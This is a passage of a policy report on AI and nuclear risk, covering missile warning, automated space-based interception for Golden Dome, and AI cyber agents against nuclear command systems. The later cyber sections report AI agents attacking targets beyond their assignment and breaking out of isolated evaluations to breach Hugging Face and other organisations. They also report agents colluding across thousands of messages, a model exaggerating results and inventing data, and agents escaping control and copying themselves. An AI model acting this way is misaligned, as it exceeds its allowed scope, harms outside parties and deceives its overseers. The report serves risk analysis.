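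None of these participants was a trained warning officer who believed that a nuclear attack might be under way, so the experiments can't predict how often such officers would make the same mistakes. The historical cases are more encouraging, but the officers in them could check other evidence. Petrov had radars that showed nothing, and the officers at SAC had a telephone line to NORAD. Software that combines all the evidence before anyone sees it would remove that kind of check. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) also worried that people would lose their skills as they came to rely on machines.

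Procedures can have the same effect as bias. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack, whether or not he believed it. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's message with data directly from the sensors.

Frequent false alarms can also make officers trust a system too little, and an officer who has dismissed many of them may be slow to accept a real warning. After the November 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

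### The case for AI, and its limits

Better software could reduce that complacency by filtering out harmless detections. Agahi describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. She also suggests that AI could search sensor readings for unusual patterns that indicate a fault. In June 1980, such software could have flagged within a second that the reported number of missiles was changing in a physically impossible way. In 1995, a program that matched radar tracks with notices of planned launches might have identified the Norwegian rocket.

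Much of this doesn't require AI. Within months of the June 1980 alarms, NORAD had added programs that traced each warning message from input to output, changed the format of its test messages and installed a display of what it was sending. It also moved software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million, so that simulated attacks could no longer reach the live system. These were ordinary engineering fixes for known faults. Machine learning would be most useful against faults that nobody has thought to write a rule for, and there will probably always be some. The GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, the summary of its 1985 testimony, reported that false events had not stopped.

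The claim that AI would give leaders more time is weaker. Software can shorten the time analysts spend comparing data, but it can't make a missile rise above a radar's horizon sooner. An AI system that produced a confident assessment from satellite data alone might even encourage leaders to decide before radar data arrived, and so lose the independent check. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop thought AI could in practice shorten decision time by encouraging quicker decisions. At a later meeting, described in the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis because it allows time for diplomacy.

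The earlier workshop's summary also recommends comparing AI with other ways to gain time. A state with secure missile submarines could gain hours rather than seconds by giving up launch on warning. For such a state, a false warning is also more dangerous than a missed or late one. A state that relies on vulnerable silos has more to lose from a missed attack, so it may accept more false alarms.

AI makes missile warning safer if it works as an additional check on a system that already has independent sensors, and if leaders use any minutes it saves to deliberate. To work as that check, it has to be trained on separate data and run alongside the existing system for years before anyone relies on it. Officers also have to see the raw satellite and radar reports as well as its conclusions. A program that could only flag possible errors, and never declare an attack, would be safer still, provided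 that officers didn't take the absence of a flag as proof that a warning was real.

AI makes missile warning more dangerous, as critics argue, if it merges all the data into a single assessment for a government that plans to launch on warning. The danger is greatest in a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and the enemy may be using unfamiliar missiles. If a strike or malfunction has also disabled a radar, the officers on duty may have only the program's confidence score to rely on.

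## Does missile defence leave time for a human decision?

A government that receives a missile warning can try to shoot the missile down as well as decide whether to retaliate. Firing an interceptor is much less grave than launching a nuclear weapon, but the order may have to come much sooner. How soon depends on where in the missile's flight the defender tries to hit it.

### Boost, midcourse and terminal phases

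An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines for a few minutes, coasts through space and then re-enters the atmosphere. The durations below come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), which focuses on North Korean missiles.

| Phase | Duration | Target | American systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3–5 minutes | The whole missile, engines burning | None yet; interceptors in orbit under development |
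| Midcourse | 20–30 minutes | The warhead, among decoys and debris | Ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California; possibly Aegis warships |
| Terminal | Under 1 minute | The warhead, from an altitude of about 100 km down | Possibly an upgraded version of THAAD, an army system built for shorter-range missiles |

The midcourse phase leaves the most time for a human decision. Deaile writes in *Missile Defense Reimagined* that after the usual satellite and radar warning, leaders can still confer before they authorise an interception. The main difficulty is telling the warhead from decoys, because in a vacuum a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The American Physical Society found that no missile defence had yet proved effective against realistic ICBM threats, and expected American capabilities to stay low for 15 years.

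The terminal phase is too short for a discussion, but sensors will have tracked an ICBM's warhead for 20 minutes or more by then, so commanders can approve the shot before the warhead re-enters the atmosphere. They don't get that much warning of short-range missiles, whose whole flight may last only a few minutes.

During a missile's boost phase, its exhaust is easy to see and it hasn't released its decoys yet. But the defender starts with no track of the missile and has to hit it before its engines stop.

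Supporters argue that missile defence gives leaders more time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A speaker quoted in the Reagan Foundation's *Defending the Homeland* said that a working system would give the president time to decide how to respond. This is plausible for an attack by a few missiles, if the president trusts the defence enough to wait. But to intercept missiles in the boost phase, someone else must quickly decide whether to launch the interceptors.

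### A time budget for a shot from space

A space-based interceptor is a satellite that carries a rocket and a "kill vehicle", which destroys the target by colliding with it. In *Space-based Missile Defense*, Wright (2026) assumes that the attacking missile burns for three minutes, as American and Russian solid-fuel missiles do and Chinese ones probably do. North Korea's Hwasong-18 appears to burn out slightly sooner.

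According to an American Physical Society conference abstract, *The "Golden Dome": Space-Based Interceptors and Their Implications*, even an automatic system probably couldn't fire until 45 seconds after a rocket's ignition. It would usually need at least another 30 seconds to determine whether the rocket was an ICBM on an attack trajectory.

| Seconds after ignition | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–45 | Satellites detect the exhaust and track the missile until software can estimate a meeting point |
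| 45–75 | Software and officers judge whether it is an attack, and someone approves or refuses the shot |
| 75–180 | The interceptor leaves its orbit and flies to the missile |
| 180 | The engines burn out, and the warhead has the speed it needs to reach its target |

The interceptor has 105 seconds to reach the missile, near the lower end of the range of about 100 to 200 seconds in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome*. There is no time for a second attempt. An earlier American Physical Society study also found that the defence could fire only once, according to Physics Today's *APS study points to severe limits on boost phase missile defense*.

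The 30 seconds before firing are mainly for collecting evidence. If the software needs 20 seconds to work out where the missile is heading, the officer has 10 seconds left to read the result, check it against other information and decide whether to fire.

The defender can gain more time by putting more interceptors in orbit. Because these keep moving, only a few are near any given launch site at any moment. According to the abstract, defending the continental United States against one solid-fuel missile would take 4,000 interceptors, assuming 30 seconds to assess the launch and one interceptor fired at each missile. Ten missiles launched together would require 40,000.

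Extra decision time comes out of the interceptor's flight, so each interceptor covers less of the Earth. If its reach is proportional to its flight time, *t* seconds, the area it covers shrinks with the square of that time. The number needed against one missile is then roughly:

N = 4,000 × (105/t)²

| Time to assess and approve | Flight time left | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 135 seconds | about 2,400 |
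| 30 seconds | 105 seconds | 4,000 |
| 60 seconds | 75 seconds | about 7,800 |
| 90 seconds | 45 seconds | about 22,000 |

Only the figure of 4,000 comes from the abstract. The other figures are rough, and they understate how much waiting enlarges the constellation because the formula leaves out the time an interceptor needs to accelerate. They show why designers want to shorten or remove human approval, because a second half-minute of waiting would nearly double the constellation.

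Automation would not help much against missiles designed to defeat such a system. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) modelled the cost of space-based interceptors and found that burn time is a key factor in the size of the constellation. Wright cites Pentagon studies showing that engineers could build long-range missiles that burn out in less than a minute. An automatic shot at 45 seconds would then leave the interceptor less than 15 seconds to reach the missile before burnout. The attacker would need years to replace its existing missiles, but could eventually remove any advantage the defender had gained by taking people out of the decision.

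A successful interception also has consequences that nobody would have time to weigh. Wright says the collision probably wouldn't destroy the warhead, which would fall short and could still explode where it landed. A warhead aimed at the United States from the north could land in Canada.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

These interceptors would be part of Golden Dome, the American programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025 to defend the country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. He promised to finish it within his term, with a success rate near 100 per cent. *Golden Dome Czar Studying Architecture Options* (Liang, 2025) describes a plan for one layer of interceptors in space and three on land. Most of the work is connecting radars, satellites and interceptors that different military services bought separately.

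The Pentagon's cost estimate for Golden Dome has risen from $175 billion to $185 billion. Ayala Arboleda and Sooi (2026), in *Golden Dome for America and its Impact on Nuclear Strategic Stability*, report budget analyst Todd Harrison's calculation that even $3.6 trillion would probably not achieve the near-perfect defence Trump described. *The Pentagon is quietly betting Golden Dome on a consortium* attributes an estimate of $1.2 trillion over 20 years to the Congressional Budget Office, but the article is from an automatically generated website, which is a weak source for an official figure. These totals cover different systems and periods, so we can't tell from them alone how far over budget the programme will go.

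General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in December 2025 that it would have some operational capability by summer 2028 but not its final one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Details Begin to Emerge*. The space-based interceptors are at an early stage. Twelve companies, including SpaceX, Lockheed Martin and Anduril, hold prototype contracts worth up to $3.2 billion. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) reports that in August the competition passed the first of four stages, which covered designs and component tests. The companies still have to build interceptors that can go into space, prove that they work there and connect them to the wider system before the Pentagon decides whether to buy them.

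Work on sensors and software is further along. In July 2026 the Space Development Agency ordered 36 more tracking satellites for about $1.75 billion, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Golden Dome for America*. Nine companies are building the command network. In March, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome* reported that Guetlein called the network's performance in a live demonstration "comparable" to that of existing systems. The programme has also held two live-fire exercises, which were meant to validate the software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). None of this tests whether the software can recognise an attack within 30 seconds of the earliest possible shot.

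### How much do officials and contractors want to automate?

Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor developing its own space-based interceptor, has made some of the boldest public statements about automation. Patrick Biltgen, its vice president for space AI, called the human "the weak point in the loop" at an online event in 2025. He said that "full auto mode" might be necessary in some scenarios, provided the system had been properly verified and validated (SpaceNews, *Pentagon's Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture*, 2025).

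Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that Dan Wald spoke of moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for fire control, which could reduce the number needed from a dozen to two. Wald is a contractor, so his remark is not a statement of Army policy. The article also describes Pentagon slides that mention an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" without explaining who would approve a shot.

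Booz Allen, which has a commercial interest in the answer, advertises its Brilliant Swarms interceptors as satellites that autonomously track, target and intercept missiles under "human-on-the-loop" control. Wright concludes that the satellites, at 40 to 80 kg each, are too light to do what the company promises, because most of an interceptor's mass is the propellant it needs to reach the missile in time.

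Army officers have also asked for more automation, with some limits. In Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), Major General Frank Lozano, who was responsible for Army missile programmes, said the Army would list what each operator does, identify the data behind each decision and write software to make the same decisions. At certain "trigger points", the software would have to hand the decision back to a person. Lozano later told Defense One (2025) that AI could allow engagement centres to run with minimal crews. The article adds that people who have relied on AI surveillance would need to catch up on events before deciding, and a boost-phase shot allows almost no time for that.

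Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the Army's space and missile defence command, wants a system that identifies a threat and selects the interceptor by itself (Defense One, *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, 2025). He was discussing drones as well as missiles. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, goes further and argues that Golden Dome's command system must make decisions without human input (Sherman, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, 2025).

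Guetlein thinks officers should be able to choose the level of automation, and told reporters in August 2026 that they would be able to set it "from none to fully automated". In September he said the system could keep a human in the loop for everything in peacetime and become more automated as a threat accelerated.

### Approval given in advance

Rules of engagement are orders that tell forces when they may fire. They can allow a machine to act within seconds because commanders have already decided what it should do in certain circumstances. For a space-based interceptor, such rules might permit automatic fire only if all of these conditions hold:

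1. The launch comes from an area that commanders have listed.
2. The exhaust and acceleration match a known type of ICBM.
3. The track points towards the United States or an ally.
4. No government has announced a space launch or test that fits the track.
5. A senior commander has switched on automatic fire for the current crisis.

The main human decision is then whether to put the system in automatic mode, which a commander might decide hours or days before any launch. An operator on duty can still switch it back to manual or cancel a particular shot, but with ten seconds to act and no independent information, the operator probably won't intervene.

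Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but say Guetlein's description doesn't specify who decides that a threat has accelerated, or what happens if an enemy learns what makes the system more automatic. They cite Israel's civil defence command, which can issue a public warning within seconds of a radar detection, as a model for rules written in advance. But a mistaken interception would destroy another country's rocket, which is more serious than sending people to shelters unnecessarily.

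Engineers could give people more time by letting them cancel a shot after firing. Wright's kill vehicle carries communications equipment and thrusters, so a controller could in principle order it to miss. If the system fired automatically at 45 seconds, officers would have up to 135 seconds to cancel. Each cancelled shot would waste an interceptor and might open a gap in the defence. The enemy might also jam the communication link, or treat the interceptor's launch as an attack in itself.

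### Accidents with earlier air defences

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its computerised Aegis system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. One had also linked it to a military identification code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. The US Navy's investigation found that the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. A person approved the shot, so keeping a human in the loop did not prevent the error. The investigation concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread accurate data.

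Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March one battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing its crew of two. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad, that the jet's identification signal had probably failed and that the battery lacked full communications with other units.

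On 2 April another Patriot battery killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after the system had falsely reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, expecting to decide separately whether to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were available. A system with adjustable levels of automation, like the one Guetlein proposes, could fail in the same way if officers misunderstood its current setting.

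The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks. With so many friendly aircraft near so many batteries, even a very rare classification error was likely to kill someone eventually. The board also criticised the largely automatic procedures and the training that had taught operators to trust the software.

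A rule requiring approval doesn't help if a crew ignores it. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran and killed 176 people. Iranian investigators said the crew had failed to realign its radar after moving, so the airliner appeared to come from the wrong direction. The operator couldn't reach his superiors for permission and fired without it.

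People can also die when defenders hold fire. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, an American base in Jordan. An enemy drone arrived as a friendly one was returning, the defenders fired no interceptor, and three soldiers died.

### What would a mistaken interception cost?

Countries other than the United States launch roughly 100 rockets into orbit each year. If Golden Dome misidentified one in 1,000 of them as an attack and fired automatically, it would shoot at a rocket that was not an attack about once a decade, and missile tests would add to the risk. Early in flight, a satellite launcher can look much like an ICBM, because both climb on large rocket engines and may still change course. Advance notice of launches would help, and Ayala Arboleda and Sooi recommend stronger arrangements for notifying other states.

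Shooting down a space rocket by mistake would usually do little direct damage by the standards of nuclear war. The owner would lose the rocket and perhaps a satellite worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and any astronauts aboard could die. Most of the debris would fall back to Earth, because the rocket wouldn't have reached orbital speed. A mistaken nuclear launch, by contrast, could kill hundreds of thousands of people with a single warhead. No one could call it back, and the victim would have strong reason to retaliate.

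The larger danger of a mistaken interception is the other government's response. If the target was a Russian or Chinese test missile, Moscow or Beijing might think that the United States had begun an attack on its nuclear forces. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that the launch is an attack, *k* the chance that the interceptor prevents the damage, *B* the number of deaths the missile would cause and *C* the expected deaths from a mistaken shot. Firing saves lives on average only if:

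p × k × B > (1 − p) × C

Suppose the missile would kill a million people, which the American Physical Society considers possible for one warhead over a major city, and the interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. If firing by mistake could kill only a crew of three, firing makes sense even when the chance of an attack is below one in 100,000. But if firing by mistake has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people, the expected toll of a mistake is 100,000 deaths. Firing then makes sense only if the chance of an attack is above about 17 per cent.

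In peacetime, nearly every unexpected launch is a test or a space launch, so the probability of an attack would normally be far below the 17 per cent threshold. That supports Guetlein's plan to keep people in the loop then. In a crisis, an attack is more likely, which strengthens the case for automatic fire, but a mistaken shot is also more likely to start a war. If the chance of a mistaken shot starting a war rose to one in 100, the threshold would rise to about 67 per cent. A commander deciding whether to allow automatic fire therefore has to consider both how likely an attack is and how the other side would react to a mistake, which the interceptor's software can't reliably estimate.

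## What could automated cyber operations do to nuclear command systems?

Missile warning and missile defence depend on computers, and an enemy can interfere with computers without firing anything. A cyber operation can copy data, stop a system from working or feed it false information. No government has publicly reported an operation that disabled or took over another state's nuclear command system (NC3), so analysts have to reason from the design of these networks, incidents elsewhere and simulations.

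### Gaps in an isolated network

Militaries keep the most sensitive parts of NC3 off the public internet, and some of the equipment is so old that outsiders have few ways to connect to it. Until 2019, a US Air Force network for sending launch orders used eight-inch floppy disks. Senior American commanders have told the Senate that the cyber threat to the existing system is small, partly because the system is old. This protection won't last. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer report in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) that the United States has devoted more than $77 billion to replacing old equipment with modern digital systems.

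An isolated network still needs parts, software and repairs from outside. Stuxnet, malware that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. The plant had no internet connection, so a person or a device must have carried the malware in. It then spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere. In 2020 investigators found that Russian hackers had tampered with a software update from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. The Department of Energy said the malware had reached only business networks.

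Some weaknesses come from the military's own mistakes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in the New York Times in 2017 that the Pentagon had found one in the mid-1990s that could have let outsiders take control of a radio transmitter in Maine. The transmitter sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not act on an unexpected order without confirmation from a second source. Blair's account rests on interviews with officials. In October 2010, crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. At first nobody could rule out an attack, but the cause was a badly installed circuit card.

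Governments also expose NC3 deliberately when they use the same satellites, data centres and links for nuclear and conventional missions. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) examines which parts of such a network matter most and how hard they are to attack.

| Part of the network | Why it matters | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual sensors | Each supplies only part of the picture, so losing a few does little harm | There are many types, and an attacker needs a different method for each |
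| Data-processing centres | They combine nuclear and conventional intelligence | Backup power and equipment shorten any shutdown |
| Weapon components, such as chips | Many weapons may contain the same part | Compromising a supplier takes years |
| Command posts | There are few, and the whole force depends on them | Access is extremely restricted |
| Satellite links | Their ground stations often stay in one place, which makes them easier targets than mobile radios | Encryption, and the need to be in the right position |
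| Cables | They are the most secure way to send orders over a country's own territory | An attacker needs physical access, which is easier to get under the sea |

A network with a few large centres is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker who gets into one can expect a large effect. Schneider argues that this could make a state confident enough to strike first. If the centre also serves conventional forces, the enemy may attack it to win a conventional battle, causing inadvertent escalation. A purely nuclear network with many small centres would be the most resilient, but also the least efficient and most expensive. These are hypotheses from network theory, and there are no known attacks on NC3 to test them against.

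Schneider considers false data more dangerous than a shutdown, because operators who discover it may then distrust everything else on their screens. An intruder who understood the system would also try to make the displays at different command posts agree, because a mismatch helped expose the false alarm of June 1980.

Lindsay writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that the difficulty of gaining remote access to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and covert control over it "cannot be overstated". He still thinks attempts could cause confusion and miscalculation in a nuclear crisis, and they wouldn't have to succeed to do so.

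### Why spying can look like preparation for a nuclear strike

James Acton's argument about entanglement starts with a conventional war in which each side has good reasons to attack command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cites Russian early-warning radars, which also track objects in space. The United States might attack them to protect its satellites, but Russia could conclude that it was being blinded before a nuclear strike.

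Acton (2018) calls this "misinterpreted warning", because the victim mistakes an attack with a conventional purpose for preparation for nuclear use. He also describes a "damage-limitation window". A state may plan to reduce the harm of a nuclear war by destroying some enemy missiles and intercepting the rest, which requires sensors and communications. If it is losing these in a conventional war, it may feel pressure to act while it still can. Both pressures can arise even if the victim's second-strike forces are safe, and fear for those forces would add to them.

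Cyber operations add further ways to misread an enemy. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, describes three:

- The victim may mistake espionage for an attack.
- Malware may spread by accident from a conventional system to a nuclear one.
- The victim may blame a rival for something a third party did.

The spread of malware is a practical concern. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled modems on a commercial satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The same attack cut off remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

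Espionage is easy to mistake for preparation for an attack, because spies and attackers both first have to get into a network and learn how it works. According to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a network's operator often can't tell which of the two an intruder intends. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, China finds foreign software in a communication link that serves missile units with both conventional and nuclear warheads. American operators may have put the software there two years earlier just to read messages, but Chinese officers can see only that someone has access and might be able to cut the link. Washington could say it was only spying, but it would have to admit to the operation, and Beijing might not believe it.

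Acton explains how a government could reasonably misread an intrusion, but not how often this would happen. Officers might remove the software, switch to another link and say nothing. They are more likely to fear an attack on their nuclear forces if other events also suggest one, such as strikes on radars or the loss of a missile submarine.

### What changes when an AI agent runs the operation

Until recently, skilled people chose the targets of state cyber operations and adapted the operations as they went. Researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expect AI agents to take over much of this work. In Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* (2026), they define a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" as one that could run an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. They think such agents could be feasible before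 2030. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) discusses military agents that plan and carry out cyber operations without human help.

An agent's speed leaves its owner less time to notice a mistake and stop it. The victim also has less time to investigate one incident before the next.

Agents would also let a state run many more operations at once. If the chance that one operation touches a nuclear-linked system by mistake is *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent operations does so is:

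P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each operation against a conventional military network has a one in 1,000 chance of affecting a nuclear command system by mistake. With 50 operations a year, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 5 per cent. With 1,000, it is 63 per cent. If using agents caused that increase, they would have to make a twentieth as many mistakes per operation as people do to keep the annual risk at about 5 per cent.

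As with an undersea drone, the owner may lose contact with an agent. An agent inside an isolated network may have no way to contact its owner, or may risk exposure by doing so, and the owner may then be unable to call it off.

An agent can also do things that nobody asked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran simulations with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model completed an unrequested attack through a software supplier, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Ordinary users can't switch off these safeguards, but a military agency that built its own agent would probably leave them out.

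### What agents had done by late 2026

AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 the newest models were ahead of that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Irregular, a security company cited by Just Security, found that leading models almost always failed expert-level challenges until mid-2025 but solved 60 per cent of them by late that year. OpenAI first rated a model's cyber risk "High" in February 2026. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the next level up, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). This evidence points to rapid progress, but the tests don't show that an agent could get into a guarded military network with few outside connections.

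States have begun to use AI agents in real operations. In November 2025 the company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 targets, and that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic also said the model had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. A false report of success would be especially dangerous in an operation against NC3, because a leader might order a strike believing that the enemy couldn't retaliate.

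In 2026 several agents reached real outside systems without permission while their developers were testing or training them:

- **OpenAI, July.** Agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, investigated for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how the evaluation was scored.
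- **Anthropic, from April.** Three of its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems.
- **OpenAI, summer.** Agents probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

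None of these cases involved nuclear command. They also happened in evaluations and training rather than in military operations, where commanders might impose stricter controls or accept greater risks.

The Hugging Face attack is still relevant to Acton's argument because OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. A government in the same position could sincerely deny an intrusion that its own agent had carried out, and the victim would probably think it was lying.

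### Two accounts of how agents could cause a catastrophe

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy worry that AI agents could cause inadvertent escalation, though they don't expect agents to make governments more willing to start a nuclear war. In their scenario, cheaper operations lead states to attack military networks more often, and one of these attacks spreads to a nuclear system or appears to target it. The victim finds the intrusion during a crisis and has to respond before anyone can clarify its purpose. Each step depends on an assumption.

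States will plausibly run more cyber operations, though an intelligence agency may hold back if an AI agent's mistakes could expose the agency's methods. Whether an operation can spread to nuclear command systems depends on the country. Old American equipment has few connections to other systems, so the risk should grow as the United States modernises and links more of its systems. There is little public information about how well Russia, China, India or Pakistan separate their nuclear networks from other networks.

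The risk depends heavily on when operations take place. In the earlier example, 1,000 operations a year lead to an average of one mistaken contact with a nuclear-linked system. If severe crises take up 1 per cent of the time and operations are spread evenly over the year, a contact will coincide with a crisis about once a century. But states have more reason to attack military networks during a crisis. If half of all operations took place during crises, such a contact would happen about once every two years on average.

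The weakest assumption is that leaders would have no time to find out what had happened. After discovering an intruder, a state with submarines at sea can usually investigate for hours or days, even if it has lost some communications. The time shrinks to minutes only if the intrusion coincides with a missile warning, or if the government fears it is about to lose its ability to order retaliation.

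Dubber and Lazar expect states to build agents that can attack power, water and fuel supplies, because threatening these gives a state leverage over its rivals. Competition could lead states to deploy the agents before testing them fully. An agent that escaped its owner's control could copy itself to computers around the world, and defenders could never be sure they had removed every copy. Dubber and Lazar also suggest that a smaller power might build a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the network.

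The paper deals with civilian infrastructure and doesn't explain how nuclear war could result. Acton's work suggests one way, since a government could blame a rival for a stray agent's attack. A cyber dead hand could also mistake an ordinary network failure for an attack and retaliate against an innocent nuclear-armed state.

Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that agents are too unreliable to survive on their own by pointing to WannaCry and NotPetya, simple worms that caused more than $14 billion in losses in 2017 without being able to adapt. The comparison supports their claim about poorly defended civilian networks better than any claim about NC3. They also accept that running a large model across many scattered computers would be slow and difficult, and in 2025 they considered planning a whole operation the technology's weakest part. The Hugging Face attack suggests that agents have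 since become much better at working together, but those agents ran on their developer's computers and didn't have to find computers to run on.

### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a wargame to test how people might react to cyber threats against NC3. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. About 15 per cent of the players were cyber experts and a similar share were nuclear experts. Each team wrote one response plan for a mild crisis and another for a severe one, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear attack.

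The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Some teams had an "exploit", a way to cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Some had a "vulnerability", which meant the neighbour could do the same to them. Some had both, and the control group had neither.

| Team's position | Nuclear alert in the mild crisis | Cyber attack on NC3 in the severe crisis | Nuclear use in the severe crisis |
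|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30%, together with the control group | 0% |
| Neither (control group) | 28% | Just over 30%, together with the vulnerability-only group | 0% |

In the game, no team used nuclear weapons unless it had an exploit, although many scholars had expected a vulnerable state to use its weapons before it lost them. In the vulnerability-only group, 60 per cent of players in the mild crisis and 48 per cent in the severe one said the vulnerability had made them more restrained. One player explained that the team doubted whether its deterrent was real.

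The exploit made teams bolder. In the severe crisis, 43 teams described plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 included a cyber attack on NC3, and 19 of the 39 combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. Many players thought a cyber attack was less escalatory because it was covert. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still wrote one into their plans, though nobody had told them it would work.

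Vulnerability to cyber attack also created a more indirect danger through the way teams responded to it. Some gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons or planned to automate retaliation, so that a cyber attack couldn't prevent a nuclear response. The paper quotes several such plans but doesn't give the percentage of teams that chose either measure. One team told commanders to launch nuclear weapons in response to a successful attack on NC3, even without a nuclear attack. Under those orders, a spying operation mistaken for sabotage could start a nuclear war.

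If the four groups were about equal in size, the 21 and 11 per cent that used nuclear weapons were only about six and three teams. The teams wrote plans but didn't face an opponent who could respond. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful, to see whether even an extreme cyber threat would lead to nuclear use. The game had no AI agents. Its main implication for them is that an attacker's overconfidence may be more dangerous than a victim's fear, and an agent that exaggerates its success would add to that overconfidence.

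### Automated defence

Governments also want agents to protect their networks. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, quoted by Just Security, the US government promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both "network defense and disruption". Disruption can mean interfering with an attacker's computers. If those computers also support nuclear forces, an agent sent to stop an attack could cause the misunderstanding that Acton describes. If the other side's defences responded automatically, the two systems could also end up in a loop, each reacting to the other.

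Defensive AI can find flaws in NC3 before an enemy does and search far more network data for signs of an intruder than people can. Schneider adds that machine learning can help maintain a warning picture when some sensors fail. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warn that attackers may still gain more at first, because finding a flaw has usually been quicker than repairing it. The problem may be worse in nuclear systems, where engineers have to test every change thoroughly.

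A defensive agent on a nuclear network also faces a conflict that one on a bank's network doesn't, because the nuclear network has to deliver genuine orders and block false ones. If the agent cuts a suspicious link, it may stop an intruder, or it may cut the president off from the missiles. A crew would see much the same thing as the officers in Wyoming who lost contact with 50 missiles in 2010 and didn't know why. An agent that only alerted officers would avoid this danger, but an attack lasting seconds could be over before they acted.

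### Why has hacking so rarely led to war?

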